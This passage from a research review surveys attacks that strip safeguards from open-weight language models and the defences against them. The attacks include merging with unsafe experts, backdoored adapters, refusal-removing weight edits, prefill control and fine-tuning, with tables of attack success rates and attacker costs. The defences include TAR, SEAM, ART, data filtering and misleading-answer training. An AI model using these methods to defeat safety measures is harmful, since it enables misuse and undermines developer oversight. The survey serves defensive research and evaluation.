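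Other defences change the weights without first checking whether anyone has tampered with them. Zhang and colleagues tested several against RogueMerge. The table combines both groups of harmful requests and gives the merged model's average ability as a percentage of the base model's.

| Defence | Jailbreaking success | Average ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 128 |
| Fine-tune the attacker's expert on clean data | 58.3% | 128 |
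| Train the expert to imitate a smaller, trusted model | 65.5% | 126 |
| Clip large weight changes, mild limit | 46.5% | 117 |
| Clip large weight changes, medium limit | 40.3% | 115 |
| Clip large weight changes, strict limit | 29.5% | 114 |

Fine-tuning on clean, general instruction data preserved the model's abilities but removed little of the attack, and training for longer didn't help. A more direct way to restore refusals would be to train the merged model on harmful requests paired with refusals.

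Clipping limits how far an expert can move the weights from the base model. The strictest limit removed more than half of the attack's success, although a merge of benign experts would score only about 14% on the same mixture of requests. It also reduced average ability to 114, compared with 123 for an unclipped merge of benign experts. Zhang and colleagues consider such losses prohibitive, but a company that put safety first might accept them. Clipping did little to stop the merged model from revealing its confidential instructions.

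Hammoud's method of using safety examples to choose the merging coefficients assigned nearly all the weight to one of the two models when tested against TrojanMerge. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* counts this as a failure of the defence because it doesn't produce a balanced merge. But the company would end up with roughly one of the two models, which are far less harmful separately than merged, and it would see from the lopsided coefficients that something was wrong.

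Merging can weaken a backdoor. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) proposes averaging a suspicious model with several others, so that each model's hidden behaviour has less influence. Zhang's tests suggest that this stops simple backdoors, since one planted by ordinary fine-tuning succeeded every time before merging and never afterwards. Merging is less effective against attackers who expect it. When Liu and colleagues merged a LoRATK adapter with one trained for safety, the backdoor's success rate fell only from 99.6% to 90.6% on medical questions and to 98.5% on programming problems.

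*Backdoor Vectors* (2025) proposes a defence that subtracts a backdoor's effect from the merged weights and reports that this defence works even against unknown backdoors. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) warns that subtraction can also damage useful abilities, because the weights behind a backdoor are hard to separate from those the tasks need. The paper proposes working with the model's internal activations instead.

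*LoRA-Patch* (2026) also uses activations, to clean an untrusted adapter without changing the base model. It needs only small sets of harmful and harmless prompts, and the defender doesn't have to know the trigger. But it checks a single adapter for signs of tampering, and adapters like Ding's may show few until someone combines them.

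## Can safeguards be defeated without fine-tuning?

Someone who has downloaded Heron can attack its safeguards without training it, by merging it with an unsafe model, editing its weights directly, altering its internal activations while it runs, or controlling the text it works from. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses "tampering" for any change to a model's weights or activations, so fine-tuning is one form of it.

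An attacker can also get past refusals by controlling the text, though this isn't tampering in this sense. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) points out that people who run a model on their own computer can decide how its answer begins, with no provider's filters to block them. Recent reasoning models are still vulnerable to this.

A threat model limited to fine-tuning leaves all of these routes out, and some of them cost less than fine-tuning does.

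### Refusing and not knowing

Heron may fail to give a useful answer to a question about a dangerous pathogen because it refuses to share what it has learned or because it never learned the answer. An attacker who removes the refusals gets whatever Heron has learned. If it has learned nothing about the subject, the attacker gets a guess and still has to supply the missing knowledge through training or in the prompt.

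Most defences in the earlier sections protect refusals, though TAR also has a version that suppresses knowledge. Unlearning methods such as RMU are meant to remove knowledge, but a model that recovers the knowledge after a little training had probably kept most of it.

### Hardened models under attacks that need no training

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and SEAM against two attacks that involve no training. One makes a fixed edit to the model's internals, and the other controls how its answer begins. They reasoned that pretrained models already contain much harmful knowledge, so attackers often fine-tune a model only to stop it from refusing.

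They applied both defences to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and had another model judge whether each answer to a set of BeaverTails requests was harmful.

| Model | No attack | Control of the answer's opening | Internal edit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |

SEAM gave little protection against the edit. Its self-destruction mechanism has no effect because the attacker doesn't use gradient descent. A single edit, chosen in advance and applied to every input, lowered the SEAM model's MMLU accuracy only from 63.0% to 61.5%, so the model kept nearly all of its general ability.

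Controlling the answer's opening had little effect on these models, but on a small Qwen model protected with SEAM, it raised the attack success rate from 1% to 34% without any edit to the model.

The figures for the internal edit are close to a worst case because the researchers tried 96 variants of it on each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them produced a harmful answer. They also measured what an attacker could do with fewer tries.

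| Variants tried | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| 1, picked at random | 4% | 5% |
| 20, picked at random | 39% | 19% |
| 1, picked for its success on other requests | 58% | 6% |
| 10, picked for their success on other requests | 70% | 15% |
| All 96 | 73% | 26% |

An attacker needs only one good variant against SEAM, though finding it takes some effort. Against TAR, the best single variant did hardly better than no attack, and most of the rise to 26% came from trying many variants on each request. An attacker who does that must also identify which of the 96 answers is useful.

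TAR's apparent strength came with lower MMLU accuracy, at 47.4% compared with 68.0% for the ordinary Llama. Its strength also depends on how it is measured. In a second experiment on the same Llama model and BeaverTails, with a different judge, the edit succeeded 83% of the time against TAR and 99% against the undefended model, a gap of 16 percentage points instead of 59. The paper's figures for TAR on HarmBench, another set of requests, are also inconsistent, with one table giving 33% for the full search and another giving 77%.

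Kuo and colleagues trained the defended models themselves. They used different data than SEAM's designers did and shorter simulated attacks than TAR's designers did, so their results may differ from those of the original checkpoints. They also tested only the refusal version of TAR and therefore provide no evidence about the version that suppresses weapons knowledge.

*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, a workshop abstract that describes the same tests, concludes that current open-weight defences have not moved beyond "shallow alignment". That conclusion fairly describes SEAM's result but is harsher on TAR's.

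A second study, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, appeared at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. It tested three models: Qwen3.5-9B; a one-billion-parameter Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard; and SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers built safety into its pretraining. Some attacks combined hostile instructions with control over how the answer began, while others altered the model's internal representations. The abstract reports substantial increases in harmful answers but gives no figures.

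### Training against the edit

Kuo and colleagues propose a defence called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), after the informal name for this kind of edit. Borrowing TAR's idea of simulating an attack during training, ART simulates the edit, measures how well the edited model predicts harmful answers, and updates the original weights to make those predictions worse. A second loss term keeps the unedited model refusing harmful requests.

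On a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, ART lowered the edit's success rate from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to SEAM lowered the rate from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR lowered the rate from 76% to 55%. The Gemma model with ART alone also refused 11% of harmless instructions, up from none.

The second experiment on Llama 3.1 8B compared the edit with harmful fine-tuning:

| Defence | Success of fine-tuning | Success of the internal edit |
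|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

ART gave no protection against fine-tuning, and TAR gave only a little against the edit. Combining them reduced the success of both attacks, though each still succeeded on a large share of requests. The fine-tuning attack was mild, using 1,000 examples of which 10% were harmful, so TAR would probably do worse against someone with full control of the training. The test may understate SEAM's effectiveness because it doesn't measure whether fine-tuning ruined the model's other abilities.

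### Keeping the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested the other kind of safeguard, filtering the pretraining data. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text about hazardous biology filtered out. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main pretraining stage. A more elaborate filter, in which a second model reviewed the flagged documents, took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests unrelated to biology.

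None of these models had gone through the usual training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so there was no refusal training to undo. The researchers measured knowledge with questions from WMDP. Since a model can often pick the right option without knowing the subject, they discarded the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others.

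They then fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology papers for 10,000 steps (305 million tokens). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of harmful material.

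The result depends on the attack, however. O'Brien and colleagues report fine-tuning at a single learning rate, while Rosati's team varied the rate and needed far fewer steps to bring one of the filtered models above 60% on WMDP's biosecurity questions. The two results may not measure quite the same thing. O'Brien's team had stopped training once their models could reach 50% on those questions, so a score of 60% suggests that the model learned more from the attack than the filter had removed, perhaps including how to take the test.

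Filtering was also less effective against one attack that doesn't change the model's weights. When the researchers optimized perturbations to the filtered models' activations, scores rose on the multiple-choice questions but not on the harder version. The researchers suspect that the perturbed models were using a general shortcut for multiple-choice tests.

Filtering failed most clearly when the prompt supplied the information needed to answer. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. Filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, even though the prompt contained the answer. But no model, with any combination of defences, resisted an attacker who fine-tuned it and also supplied the abstract.

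How much this matters depends on what the attacker already has. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right document for the model could also read it. The model may still help by explaining the document or applying it to a particular problem, but the test didn't measure this kind of help.

### Why filtering works for facts and not for behaviour

SafeLM's developers also filtered the pretraining data, but they targeted toxic and generally harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues attacked related models and found that the filtered models were not consistently harder to fine-tune than the unfiltered ones. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a filter can remove the facts by removing those documents. Being willing to be rude or to comply with a criminal's request takes no special knowledge, and a model can learn it from almost any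 text.

Filtering is a poor defence against many common harms, because a model doesn't need rare facts to write a threatening letter or a scam email. Refusals are the main safeguard inside the model against such requests, so Kuo's results apply in full to these harms.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues against removing hazardous knowledge, because legitimate scientists need much of it. Its method marks hazardous sentences with a special token during further pretraining, then teaches the model to answer when the token is present and to refuse when it is absent. A company hosting the model could add the token only for users it trusts. Anyone with the weights could presumably add it themselves, so the method seems better suited to hosted models than to open ones.

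### What it costs to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not many. An attacker who can run 100 steps already has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands more. They expect the training data to be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they are a fairly harmless stand-in for the dangerous data an attacker would need.

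Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a single fine-tuning run that updates all the weights takes close to ten graphics-processor hours and costs about $50 in computing, if the attacker already has suitable data. They base this on O'Brien's four fine-tuning runs, which together took about 17 hours on two graphics processors.

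Their own experiment used models that predict protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the pretraining data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but hardly affected their performance on other tasks. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model, with three billion parameters. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so the need to obtain them gave no protection. A language model that lacks unpublished laboratory know-how may be better protected.

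Two other papers from 2026 try to make the gap harder to fill, using ordinary medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data, which did less damage to the model's knowledge of related subjects such as biology than removing whole documents. In the largest model (1.8 billion parameters), an attacker needed 13 times as many training tokens to restore medical performance as in a model treated with RMU.

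Another experiment tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject it knows nothing about. After training on examples, the model whose original training data had medical words removed refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary ones. The model whose data had whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer can therefore combine data filtering with refusal training, but the filtering method affects how well the refusals work.

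In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data. Once every 50 pretraining steps, they used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed before a one-billion-parameter model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | Tokens needed |
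|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering words and phrases | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

The last method took about 20 times as much training to undo as filtering alone, and its advantage grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining. All of these token counts are far below O'Brien's 305 million, mostly because success is defined differently. A model can learn to predict the wording of medical papers well before it can answer medical questions. In the longer attacks, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the document-filtered model, though by the end it matched the model trained with words and phrases removed.

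### Answers that mislead the attacker

A defence can also let the attacker remove the refusals but spoil the answers they get. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) trains a model to behave normally as released, but to give fluent, confident and wrong answers to hazardous requests once someone has edited out its refusals. The training simulates the edit, as ART's does, and rewards answers that contain a critical error.

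Seven of the eight models he tested met the criteria he had set in advance. After a new attack on each defended model, 51% to 90% of its answers to unseen chemical and biological requests contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in the same models without the defence. When not attacked, the models refused about as reliably as before.

StrongREJECT would largely miss the effect of this defence because it doesn't check whether answers are correct. On one set of requests, the attacked Qwen3-14B scored 0.74 with the defence and 0.79 without it. Among the answers that scored at least 0.5, 98% were fatally flawed with the defence, compared with 38% without it. An attacker who judged answers in a similar way would also struggle to tell good ones from bad.

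An attacker can sometimes get around this by comparing many answers to the same request. In a small test with 64 answers per request, Russinovich could reconstruct a fully correct procedure for 2 of 24 requests (8.3%) on Qwen3-14B and 15 of 24 (62.5%) on Qwen3.5-27B. On the second model, the defence makes a single answer unreliable but often doesn't keep the information from an attacker who compares many.

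Outside information weakens the defence further. Fine-tuning the attacked Qwen3-14B on 100 answers from another model without refusals cut the share of fatally flawed answers from 83% to 30%. The model still got 38% of details right, compared with 53% for an undefended one. The defence also does nothing against someone who gets past the refusals with a clever prompt, because it responds only to changes in the model. It is also useless if an undefended copy of the same model is already public.

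The size of the effect is also uncertain. GPT-4.1 judged most of the answers, and when Russinovich recalibrated the results with an expert's judgements, the gains from the defence fell by roughly half.

A more serious objection to releasing such a model is that a procedure that fails can still hurt someone. An audit found that 6.9% of the defended models' answers might be more hazardous than correct ones, compared with 1.3% of the flawed answers from undefended models. People who download an altered copy without knowing its history could also receive false answers that sound confident. Russinovich has not released any of the defended models and says a release would need a clear warning.

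### When the weakest route decides

One could reasonably defend the experiments on TAR and SEAM by saying that both methods were meant only to resist fine-tuning. Rosati's four conditions for immunization, for example, explicitly leave out direct editing of the weights. Researchers often have to solve one part of a problem at a time, and the results for TAR with ART suggest that the partial solutions can be combined.

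This reply is weaker when a developer is deciding whether to publish a model. Both papers assume an attacker with full access to the weights, which is all the internal edit requires. Kuo and colleagues expect attackers to start with the methods that need fewer resources. According to Russinovich, the edit takes minutes on consumer hardware, and copies with refusals removed appear online within days of nearly every popular release. He also handles a limited threat model better, because he measures prompt-based attacks and reports that they work, even though he declares them outside his defence's scope.

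Suppose removing Heron's refusals by fine-tuning costs $20 for the ordinary version and $2,000 for the hardened one, while removing them with an internal edit costs $5 for either version. Hardening has made fine-tuning a hundred times as expensive, but the attacker still pays $5. When any one of several routes is enough, an attacker can take the cheapest, so strengthening the defences against the others doesn't raise the cost of the attack.

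Resistance to fine-tuning is more useful when attackers have no other way to defeat a safeguard. A customer of a fine-tuning service, for example, can't directly edit the weights of a model that stays on the provider's servers. The medical firm that trains Heron on clinical notes isn't trying to defeat its safeguards, so a safeguard that survives ordinary training would still protect the firm's users.

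A defence against harmful fine-tuning is also worth more when the model lacks the knowledge the attacker wants. Removing the refusals then gains the attacker little, and they must also train the model on that knowledge. If removing the refusals costs $5 and suitable data and training cost $50,000, a defence that makes the training harder raises the larger cost. The attacker could instead put the information in the prompt, but only if they already have it and know which document to use.

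There is little evidence yet on how well the two kinds of defence work together. In O'Brien's experiments, adding circuit breaking to a filtered model clearly helped against manipulated activations and supplied documents, but helped at most slightly against fine-tuning. None of the experiments combined filtering with TAR.
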